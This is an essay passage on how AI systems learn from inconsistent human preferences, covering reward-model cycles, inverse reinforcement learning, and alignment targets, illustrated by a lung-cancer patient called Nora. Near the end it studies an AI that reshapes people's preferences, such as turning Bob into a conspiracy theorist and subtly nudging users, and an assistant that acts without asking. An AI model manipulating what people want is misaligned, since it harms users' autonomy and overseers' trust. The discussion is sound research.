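One participant told Nielsen and Rehbeck that the choices that broke the rules were the hardest to make, and that they ended up changing all of those choices to follow the rules. A person who finds a choice that hard may have had no preference to begin with. If so, following the rules filled a preferential gap rather than correcting an error, and the participant seems to have been content with the result.

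There is nothing wrong with forming a new preference to resolve an inconsistency, but people should know that they are doing it. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker recommend that, where possible, an interviewer should ask a patient face to face to reconsider inconsistent answers about treatments. If the patient has misread a probability, the interviewer can point it out. But if the patient has never decided how to weigh a longer life against a smaller risk of dying in surgery, the answer may depend on which question the interviewer asks first. The patient's record should then show that the decision was made during the interview, because the patient may want to reconsider it before the operation.

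## Learning values from inconsistent people

Many AI systems learn what people want from choices people have already made. Their designers have to decide in advance how to handle inconsistent choices, whereas an interviewer can ask a patient to reconsider an inconsistent answer. Some systems use inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's goals from her behaviour. Others, including many language models, learn from people's comparisons between pairs of answers.

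### One choice, three readings

A person's behaviour depends on what she wants and how she goes about getting it. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) represents what she wants as a reward function, which scores every action in every situation, and her way of getting it as a planner, which turns a reward function into behaviour. All of her biases and mistakes belong to the planner. If her inconsistencies can be separated from her values, an AI system could keep her reward function and pursue it with a better planner.

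The trouble is that many combinations produce the same behaviour. Suppose the academic spends his free Saturday watching television.

| What he wants | How he chooses |
|---|---|
| To watch television | He does what he wants most |
| To do anything except watch television | He does what he wants least |
| Nothing in particular | He watches television whatever he wants |

Watching an inconsistent person on more days doesn't settle what he values, because conflicting accounts of his values can each fit everything he ever does. An observer can treat him as perfectly rational, with a utility function that gives 1 to whatever he does and 0 to everything else, or as perfectly irrational, with that function reversed. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function fits any behaviour when paired with a suitable planner. This holds even if the observer already knows what the person would do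 in every situation.

Scientists usually prefer the simplest theory that fits the data. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that writes out both. Suppose the shortest program that reproduces the academic's behaviour has a million characters. Running any correct planner on its reward function also reproduces his behaviour, so no correct pair can have a much shorter program. The readings in the table add only a few lines to the million characters, so they are among the simplest.

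A sensible account, in which he cares about strangers but was tired, must also specify how much tiredness and every other bias affect him. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but don't prove, that this makes the account longer. They do prove that, in any reasonable programming language, the sensible account is hardly simpler than its exact opposite, in which all his goals are reversed and he acts against them.

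Looking inside the person might help. In another of their examples, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and think he probably has worse cards. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and think from his confidence that he has the one hand that beats hers. If we knew whether she based her estimate of Bob's hand on the cards or on his manner, we could tell what she wanted. But we would first have to know what her brain activity represented, and neuroscientists have mostly identified value signals by assuming that animals choose what they value.

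### Assumptions about human error

People constantly attribute goals and mistakes to one another, and they often agree on these attributions. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people share further assumptions, which the two call normative because people cannot get them from observation alone.

AI researchers most often assume that people are noisily rational, meaning that they usually choose the better option, and do so more reliably when it is much better. This assumption rules out the second and third readings of the academic's Saturday, but under it, any mistake someone makes regularly counts as something she wants. Researchers have therefore added specific biases from psychology to their models, such as steep discounting of delayed rewards, or tried to learn people's errors from data. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement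 Learning*, expect that no realistic model of human behaviour will ever be free of error.

Psychology also can't settle whether a pattern is a bias. Suppose a man won't sell his mug for less than $7 but would have chosen $5 over the mug if he had never owned it. A system will sell his mug for $5 if its designer puts his loss aversion in the planner, but will keep the mug if she puts his loss aversion in the reward function. Both versions predict his behaviour equally well, so the designer, like an economist who purifies preferences, has to decide whether his loss aversion is a bias or part of what he values.

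When the assumptions are wrong, the system can learn the wrong goal. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a simulated person who sees only a few steps ahead, so he walks to a small reward nearby and never notices a larger one further away. An observer who assumes he is noisily rational concludes that the small reward is nearly as good as the large one. In the paper's simulations, assuming noisy rationality impaired learning far more than the irrationality itself did. An observer who knows how someone errs can even learn more from her than from a perfect chooser. If she errs more often when options are close in value, her choices reveal how close they are, whereas perfect choices would reveal only which is best.

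Researchers disagree about how accurate the model has to be. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved that when actions vary continuously, as in steering, an almost perfect model can still lead to a huge error about what someone wants. But their proof requires the person to behave oddly at exactly the moments the observer happens to see. They also proved that, under a condition many ordinary biases seem to meet, the expected error is at most proportional to the error in the model. In a spacecraft-landing game, small errors in the model led to small errors in the inferred goal, even with data from real players.

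Skalse and Abate (2024) are more pessimistic. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, they conclude that very mild errors in the model can cause very large errors in the inferred reward function. Hong and colleagues assume that the right model would pick out a single reward function, whereas Skalse and Abate stress that several usually fit. Both teams measure error as distance from a true reward function, which doesn't exist if the academic has no settled ranking.

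### How a score hides a cycle

Developers of language models often have people compare two replies to the same request. They use the comparisons to train a reward model, which gives each reply a numerical score, and then train the language model to produce replies that score highly. Many reward models rely on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If *r* is a reply's score, the chance that someone prefers A to B is

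P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 1.39 gives 80%.

Suppose someone asks whether to change careers, and annotators compare a thorough reply, a kind one and a brief one. They prefer thorough to kind 80% of the time, kind to brief 80%, and brief to thorough 80%. To match these rates, a reward model would have to score thorough 1.39 above kind, kind 1.39 above brief, and brief 1.39 above thorough, which is impossible. If every pair is equally common in the data, the best fit gives all three replies the same score, because each wins half of its comparisons. The model then predicts 50% for every pair, just as it would if the annotators had chosen at random.

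The result can be worse when some pairs are more common than others. Suppose the data contain 100 comparisons of thorough with kind, 100 of kind with brief, and 10 of brief with thorough. The best-fitting scores are about 1 for thorough, 0 for kind and −1 for brief. The reward model therefore predicts that people will prefer thorough to brief 88% of the time, when they actually prefer brief 80% of the time. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes more generally that what a system learns depends on which comparisons the developers happened to collect, because the formula can't express cycles.

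### Methods that keep cycles

*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) replaces the single score with a list of numbers. In the simplest version, each reply is a point on a clock face and beats any reply less than half a turn ahead of it. A reply at twelve o'clock then beats one at four, which beats one at eight, which beats the one at twelve. With more numbers, the method can represent any pattern of preferences between pairs. It reproduced artificial cycles almost perfectly, while a Bradley-Terry model did no better than guessing. But Zhang and colleagues created those cycles by judging each pair of replies on a different criterion, so the test doesn't show that annotators often have cyclic preferences.

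Another approach, Nash learning, does not use scores. As *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) describes it, two language models compete to give the reply people prefer, and the solution is a model that no rival can beat more than half the time. If a model always gave the thorough reply, a rival could win 80% of the time by giving the brief one. If it gives each of the three replies a third of the time, it wins half its comparisons against any rival. Against the brief reply, for instance, it wins ⅓ × 0.5 + ⅓ × 0.2 + ⅓ × 0.8 = 0.5. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains that a model does not need to mix replies when one reply beats all the others.

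A mixture treats the three replies evenly, but each user still gets only one, and most people would have preferred one of the others. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) objects that Nash learning is too pessimistic because it optimizes against the worst possible opponent. The paper proposes repeatedly moving from the current reply to one that people prefer.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, split preferences into a part that fits a ranking and a part that goes in a circle. They work with log-odds, the logarithm of the odds that people prefer one reply to another. Suppose people prefer A to B 88% of the time, B to C 88%, and C to A 62%. A's average log-odds against all three replies, counting 0 against itself, is (2 − 0.5) / 3, or 0.5. The averages for B and C are 0 and −0.5. These are the scores, and what they leave unexplained is the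 cycle:

| Comparison | Log-odds | Difference in scores | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| B over C | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| C over A | 0.5 | −1 | 1.5 |

Their model learned faster and more accurately than Zhang and colleagues' method on artificial data with one reply that beat all the others and three that formed a cycle. On a standard test of reward models, it averaged 57.6% with a small language model and 71.0% with a larger one, compared with 55.9% and 70.1% for Bradley-Terry. These gains are small, and the test doesn't show that cycles produced them. The split is also imperfect in practice, and the cyclic part may have absorbed some of the ranking.

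Even a perfect split of people's preferences into cyclic and non-cyclic parts would not separate errors from values. The cyclic part could come from a shortcut people would gladly drop, or from three considerations they care about but have never weighed against one another.

### One person's cycle or many people's disagreement

Pooled data can contain a preference cycle even when no individual's preferences are cyclic. Three annotators with different transitive rankings can produce one, as in the Condorcet paradox, with each preference in the cycle getting two thirds of the votes. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) finds something similar in language models, whose repeated choices can form a cycle when pooled even if they come from several coherent rankings.

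However, disagreement between annotators can't explain the 80% figures. The triangle inequality holds for a mixture of people with different rankings, just as it does for one person whose ranking changes, and here 0.8 + 0.8 − 0.2 = 1.4, which exceeds the limit of 1 by 0.4. Assuming that the same kinds of people judged all three pairs, at least 40% of the annotators must have cyclic preferences.

A Bradley-Terry model gives the options equal scores whether annotators merely disagree with each other or individuals have cyclic preferences, but the two cases call for different remedies. If annotators merely disagree, a developer could learn each group's ranking separately and nobody would have to compromise, but this won't help if individuals' own preferences are cyclic.

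### Discarding unreliable answers

Some developers remove preference cycles before training. The method in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) checks annotators' answers against a trusted reward model and corrects or gives less weight to those that create a cycle. The paper reports that cycles are more common on subjective and controversial questions. The filter removes cycles that are almost certainly mistakes, such as those among answers to an arithmetic problem, but it also removes cycles that may reflect several things people care about, such as those among replies about a career.

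*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) uses an AI judge to estimate the probability that a bias influenced each comparison, and gives suspect comparisons less weight. The paper explicitly assumes that people have true preferences beneath their biases. This was safe in its experiments because the questions had reference answers. One asks whether a woman called Linda is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is also a feminist. The second can't be more likely, and people who learn this lose nothing they value. A question about the price of a mug has no reference answer. AI judges can also be inconsistent. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) found cycles in 4.7% to 15.3% of the cases it could test, depending on the model.

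Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many annotations don't express a preference at all. In the first of two existing datasets they examined, people scored replies from a language model. The same person had scored both items in 683 nearly identical pairs, and in 20% of those pairs the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. The researchers looked closely at 44 of these cases, in which the request and reply were exactly the same, and judged that the annotator had no real attitude in 25. One person had scored a routine reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100, and discarding such scores loses no information about the person's preferences.

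They classed another 14 cases as preferences that people had constructed on the spot. In one case, an annotator rated the same neutral reply to a question about whether Kanye West is a good role model twice, scoring it 87 on one occasion and 54 on the other. The reply could seem balanced or evasive, and it is reasonable to care about both qualities. Averaging the scores to about 70 would hide the conflict between these reasons, and discarding the scores would lose both.

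In the second dataset, 100 people rated how harmful various requests were. Filtering out the most inconsistent annotators flipped the majority judgement for 18.6% of the requests. The researchers measured inconsistency by how much a person's ratings varied within a topic, compared with random selections of that person's ratings. They did not measure whether these annotators changed their answers, so the flipped judgements don't show that unreliable people had been distorting the results. Someone who rates a question about the history of weapons at 10 and a request for instructions at 100 will tend to count as inconsistent, even if she would give the same ratings every time, while someone who rates every request about weapons near 95 will tend to count as consistent.

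The more consistent half rated requests about 13 points more harmful on average. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency biases the data towards leniency. But people who consider the details of a request, and not just its topic, may also be more lenient, in which case the filter removes a point of view. The researchers say nobody yet knows whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

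Asking the same person the same question twice is a more direct test of consistency. Repeating 5% of the questions would add an estimated $250 to a $5,000 project. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a small test in which ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days. They favoured the same reply 68% of the time. Agreement was 74% when they had first called a reply much better, but only 59% when they had called it slightly better. The researchers then tested models only on the stronger preferences, which makes the test cleaner but leaves out the choices people found close.

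### Moral judgements that change

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed in up to eight respects, such as the years of life they would gain, their number of dependent children and how much they used to drink. The analysis covers 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks and passed the attention checks. Each session had 60 comparisons and included the same six pairs of patients twice, with the order and layout shuffled to make people less likely to remember them.

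On average, people departed from their own usual answer about 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair of patients. They were steadiest when seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other, and less steady when the features were more evenly divided. The researchers also fitted a simple statistical model to each person's choices in each session. The further apart two sessions were, the more the models differed, so some people seem to have changed how they decided and not just wavered on hard cases.

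Some participants relied on fewer features as the study went on. Perhaps they had concluded that a patient's drinking shouldn't count, in which case an AI system should follow their later answers. Or they may have been tired and trying to get through 60 comparisons faster, in which case their earlier answers are a better guide. Their choices would look the same either way. Other people's changes looked random, and Keswani and colleagues think that changes due to fatigue or wandering attention should not affect what a system learns.

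Random answers to a hard question aren't always careless. A participant who sees good reasons on each side may have a preferential gap, in which case she makes no mistake by picking one patient on Monday and the other on Thursday. A system that took the majority of her answers would wrongly infer that she has a weak preference. Researchers could test for a gap by giving one patient slightly more years to live and seeing whether the participant still switches between them.

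## What an AI should aim at if human preferences stay inconsistent

An AI assistant may learn a great deal about someone, find that her preferences still conflict, and have to act anyway. Suppose Nora has lung cancer and asks an assistant to arrange her treatment. These are the results for 100 patients like her:

| | Surgery | Radiation |
|---|---|---|
| Alive at the end of treatment | 90 | 100 |
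| Alive after five years | 35 | 20 |

When the assistant gives her these figures, she asks for surgery. When it gives her the deaths instead (10 and 65 for surgery, 0 and 80 for radiation), she asks for radiation. Many people would probably do the same, judging by the lung cancer study that Tversky and Kahneman reported.

Researchers have proposed at least four aims for such an assistant. The proposals differ on whether Nora could become consistent and still care about the same things.

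### What she would want on reflection

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) imagines that Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Someone who knows where the diamond is helps Fred by giving him box B, because he would ask for it if he knew too. Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligent AI should likewise work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, had become more like the people they wish to be, and had matured together. It would act where those wishes agree, and it would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring something about.

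The proposal works best for inconsistencies that resemble Fred's mistake about the boxes, but Yudkowsky didn't assume they all do. He used "muddle" for self-contradiction, as when a man wouldn't want a banana if he got one but would complain if he didn't. "Spread" is how unpredictable a person's extended wishes are, and "distance" is how hard it would be to explain them to the person as she is now. When muddle and spread are too high, the AI should leave the problem open and call a programmer, or shut down safely, rather than guess.

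A version of this for Nora would estimate what she would choose if she had time to think and saw that both sets of figures describe the same treatments. If she wishes she were less frightened, it would also estimate what she would choose with less fear. It would arrange surgery if all the estimates pointed to surgery, and otherwise leave the decision open. Yudkowsky also warned people who help a friend not to go beyond what the friend would readily agree to, so Nora should be able to hear the reasoning and refuse.

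Stuart Armstrong, who proved with Mindermann that behaviour alone doesn't reveal a person's goals, proposes a more detailed method, which would build one utility function from "partial preferences", the simple comparisons people make within their mental picture of a situation. Nora makes one when she imagines dying on the operating table and another when she imagines her grandchildren growing up. She may also have preferences about her preferences, such as a wish to be less swayed by fear. According to an internet forum reply, *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, the method sorts these preferences by level and combines them from the top down, updating its procedure after each level.

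Suppose Nora's fear counts towards radiation with a weight of 6, and her hope of a longer life counts towards surgery with a weight of 4. If she wishes that fear had half as much influence on her, the method reduces its weight to 3 before comparing the options, so surgery wins by 4 to 3. Armstrong says he is synthesising a utility function rather than learning one, because he doesn't think people have consistent preferences to discover. His method can therefore produce an answer even when an inconsistency can't be separated from a person's values, but the designer then partly determines that answer.

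The order in which someone reflects on her preferences can change what she decides. Suppose Nora believes that calm reasoning should overrule her gut feelings, but also that she should trust her gut in matters of life and death. If she starts from the first belief, she may dismiss her gut feeling as a product of fear and choose surgery. If she starts from the second, she may dismiss the calm reasoning as a way of talking herself into surgery and choose radiation. In either case she will approve of how she decided. Sorting her preferences by level doesn't help, since both beliefs are on the same level. The designer's starting weights would decide between them.

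A concept can also extend to new situations in more than one way. Armstrong later worked on how an AI should extend what it has learned to unfamiliar cases, for example when deciding whether a new combination of sausage and bread is a hot dog (AXRP, *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, 2022). Nora formed her idea of what makes a risk worth taking by deciding about mortgages and ski slopes, and it may not settle whether she should have lung surgery.

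Yudkowsky conceded that different starting definitions might lead to different endpoints, each best by its own standard, and he was content with any that turned out to be a nice place to live. That attitude is reasonable for the future of humanity if all the endpoints are good, but it doesn't help Nora, who asked the assistant because she has two acceptable endpoints and can have only one.

### Leaving the gaps in

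An assistant could instead accept that Nora has no preference between the treatments. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) studies this idea using assistance games, in which a machine tries to satisfy a person's preferences but has to learn them from her choices. The machine can act, do nothing, or let her decide whether it goes ahead. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already shown that its best move depends on how unsure it is about what she wants and how reliably she chooses.

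Suppose the assistant estimates a 60% chance that booking surgery would be worth 6 to Nora and a 40% chance that it would be worth −4. If it books without asking, the average result is 0.6 × 6 − 0.4 × 4 = 2. If it asks, and she always approves a good plan and rejects a bad one, the average is 0.6 × 6 = 3.6. But if she gives the wrong answer 40% of the time, the average falls to 0.6 × 0.6 × 6 − 0.4 × 0.4 × 4 = 1.52, so by its own estimates the assistant would do better to book without asking.

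Benavoli and colleagues prove that a person will look unreliable in this way if she has to choose between options she can't compare, because she may pick one today and the other tomorrow. A machine that assumes everyone has complete preferences could therefore take a decision away from Nora merely because she is undecided. They propose designing machines that allow for incomplete preferences and keep track of their own uncertainty. These machines would also always put an instruction to shut down ahead of every other task, so that Nora could stop the assistant however sure it was.

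We can represent a gap in someone's preferences by giving each option several numbers instead of one. The person then prefers one option to another only if it is at least as good on every number and better on at least one. For Nora, the numbers might be her chance of surviving treatment and her chance of being alive in five years. Radiation is better on one and surgery on the other, so she prefers neither. The assistant would rule out any hospital with worse results on both, then ask her to choose.

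This approach treats any inconsistency that remains after correcting errors as the absence of a preference. It can't represent a true cycle, because if A is better than B on every number and B is better than C on every number, A must be better than C. The academic with the free Saturday would count as having no preferences among his three activities, although he says he has three preferences. Anyone who thinks cyclic preferences can be reasonable will object that the method removes them.

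The method also finds gaps too easily. If Nora misread 35 survivors as 53, her answers might vary in the same way, but she would need a correction rather than a free choice. The assistant could check by asking about a hospital where 36 patients survive for five years instead of 35. If her answer still depends on the wording, she probably has no settled preference. Even then, leaving her cancer untreated is probably worse than either treatment, so the assistant needs a default in case she never decides, and her preferences don't supply one.

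### The standards of a good assistant

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think an AI should not aim to satisfy any set of preferences, however carefully revised. Preferences change over time and across contexts, and a ranking doesn't show which of two conflicting preferences should prevail. They accept that a single score works well enough for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people readily trade quality against cost. But a system that assists someone for years, in every part of her life, can't assume that she makes such trade-offs everywhere.

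They also argue that developers who train chatbots on human comparisons misdescribe what they do. Annotators mostly judge whether a reply follows instructions or avoids harm, not which reply they would want in their own lives. Their judgments are therefore evidence about what makes a good reply, and developers are already training models to meet a standard.

Equating values with preferences seems widespread. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and finds that most never define values and rely heavily on preferences as a substitute. The papers all cited at least one of four influential works on training language models and other systems with human feedback. That probably tilted the sample towards methods based on preferences, but these methods do dominate the training of chatbots.

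Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI system should meet the standards of its role rather than aim at preferences. A good assistant doesn't claim to be certain of what someone wants. It recognises that some choices are hard, and helps the person make an informed choice without making it for her. It puts her values ahead of a passing request when the two conflict, and lets those values develop without manipulating them. It also won't help her harm other people.

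An assistant like this would tell Nora that her answer changes with the wording. It would show her both sets of figures, arrange for her to talk to a surgeon and a radiologist, and then book what she decides. Like a good human secretary, it wouldn't need a theory of whether her inconsistency can be separated from her values.

But the standards can conflict too. Suppose Nora has said for years that she would do anything for more time with her family. When she asks for radiation, respecting her values seems to require the assistant to remind her of this, while respecting her right to decide may require it to keep quiet. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues leave the details for society to settle, and people disagree about how far a helper should press a sick person. Relying on standards is still progress in medicine, because doctors have long experience with rules about consent. An assistant that advises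 people about careers and friendships has much less experience of this kind to draw on.

### Values as reasons

Knowing why Nora wants each treatment might resolve the conflict. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) proposes aligning AI systems and the institutions around them together. It calls for "thick" models of value, which represent what people care about, their reasons, and the social practices that give those reasons meaning. A thick model should distinguish a commitment from an addiction, which a list of preferences can't do because both can lead to the same choices. If a man asks for help with healthy living, the assistant should find out whether he wants to enjoy being active or to live as long as possible.

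They make a different complaint about values written as plain text. They include in this category OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a method in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles. If a student asks a model for the answers to a take-home exam, the word "helpful" doesn't determine whether the model should supply them, refuse so that the student learns, or explain the ideas without giving the answers.

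A written principle might instead require a model to serve what people value and normally to treat their instructions as the best guide to that. But Nora has sincerely given two conflicting instructions, so the model would still have to judge which one better reflects what she values.

One technique represents a value as something a person pays attention to when making a meaningful choice. Edelman and colleagues describe a study by Oliver Klingefjord and colleagues in which a language model interviewed people about how ChatGPT should reply to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Some people first gave answers such as telling her not to do it because of the Bible, but after reflection they talked about whether she could consult trusted people with more life experience. Participants then judged which values were wiser to follow in that situation, and 89% of a representative sample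 of Americans called both the process and its result fair.

The assistant would ask Nora what she thinks about under each description. Perhaps the survival figures make her think of her grandchildren, and the mortality figures make her imagine dying in the operating theatre without saying goodbye. The assistant could then arrange for her family to visit before the operation. If she then chooses surgery under both descriptions, the inconsistency is gone and she has lost nothing she values. Edelman and colleagues hope to reconcile values in a similar way, by finding a broader value behind two conflicting ones. For example, respect for the listener can explain when to be honest and when to be tactful.

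This approach assumes that the inconsistency lies mostly in people's choices and that their underlying values are steadier. That may be true of Nora if she is afraid of leaving without a goodbye. If she is simply afraid of dying next week, and also wants more years, the assistant will be able to describe her conflict more fully but not resolve it.

The interview could also create the values it is meant to find. Edelman and colleagues note that after a long conversation with an AI, it is hard to tell what users wanted from what they merely accepted when the system suggested it. They raise this problem for values written as text, but it applies equally to a language model that interviews people about their reasons. They also acknowledge that work on thick models is still mostly theoretical. Kanwal and Tran (2026) add in *Constructive Alignment* that the proposal describes a well-aligned system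 but doesn't provide a way to train one.

### When the assistant shapes the answer

Each of these approaches requires the assistant to ask Nora something or estimate what she would say. If her answer depends on the wording, the assistant partly determines that answer by choosing the wording. For example, it could quote survival rates, hear her ask for surgery, and record that she wanted surgery.

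*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this problem mathematically, allowing an AI's actions to change a person's preferences as well as the world. In one example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would want to if he came to believe them. He scores the first one he sees at −100, but it converts him, and he scores each later one at 100. After three, his scores total 100, so an AI that maximises his satisfaction, as judged by his preferences at each moment, will turn him into a conspiracy theorist.

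The obvious alternatives have problems too:

| Whose preferences the AI serves | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | It changes her preferences to ones that are easier to satisfy |
| The person's at the start | It holds her to views she would have outgrown |
| The person's at the end | It may influence her in any way that she later approves of |
| Every version of the person | It may find nothing that it is allowed to do |

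Serving someone's initial preferences can even lead him to reject them. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate living as one. An AI that serves his original ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there. Making the AI consider only short-term rewards isn't a reliable solution either, since some forms of influence, such as clickbait, are rewarded immediately. Carroll and colleagues compare eight targets and conclude that each either rewards some undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. They class coherent extrapolated volition as a target that privileges one set of preferences, so somebody has to decide which set is right.

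Under the most cautious target, the AI may act only if every set of preferences the person could have ranks the result at least as high as the result of the AI doing nothing. Suppose Nora has one set of preferences after reading about survival and another after reading about deaths. If both sets rank surgery and radiation above no treatment, and she would get no treatment without the AI, then the AI may book either one, and the target doesn't determine which. If her doctor would otherwise book radiation, the AI is not allowed to book surgery, because one of the two sets ranks surgery below radiation. So what the AI may do depends on what would happen without it.

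Kanwal and Tran start from the view that AI systems will inevitably influence what people want, and try to govern that influence. They distinguish what the AI does from how it presents information and asks questions, which designers and institutions can control. They would let an AI pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being only under constraints such as these:

- It should not create lasting conflict between her immediate wants, practical goals, long-term commitments and values.
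- She should not regret the outcome when she looks back on it.
- It should not change her preferences too much or too fast, compared with how they would otherwise have developed.
- It should not make her factual beliefs less accurate.
- When it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

The limit on changing preferences addresses Nora's problem most directly, but someone has to define what counts as no change. In the lung cancer study, support for radiation was 26 percentage points higher among people who read death rates than among those who read survival rates. If Nora's doctor would have quoted survival rates, an assistant that quotes death rates makes a patient like her that much more likely to favour radiation. If the doctor would also have quoted death rates, that assistant has no influence, while one that quotes survival rates makes her less likely to favour radiation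 by the same amount. Kanwal and Tran say that the right comparison depends on the setting, and they deliberately leave the size of the limits open. They add that comparing an AI's influence with no intervention is inadequate when a person's existing preferences come from addiction or discrimination.

Two of the other constraints could backfire. An assistant could reduce the conflict among Nora's preferences by persuading her to care less about her grandchildren, but that would remove one of her values. People whose preferences an AI has changed will also tend to approve of the result, so the absence of regret means little unless the limit on influence works. Armstrong has suggested that, if a synthesised utility function seemed safe, we might even want the AI to subtly nudge people's preferences to fit it, since they would probably resent a machine telling them what they truly want.

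The constraint on factual beliefs is more useful to Nora. Both sets of figures are accurate, but if she doesn't realise that they describe the same outcomes, she has a false belief that the assistant can correct without changing her values. It could show her both sets side by side, in random order, and ask her again the next day. The order would still influence her answer, but the assistant could no longer choose in which direction.
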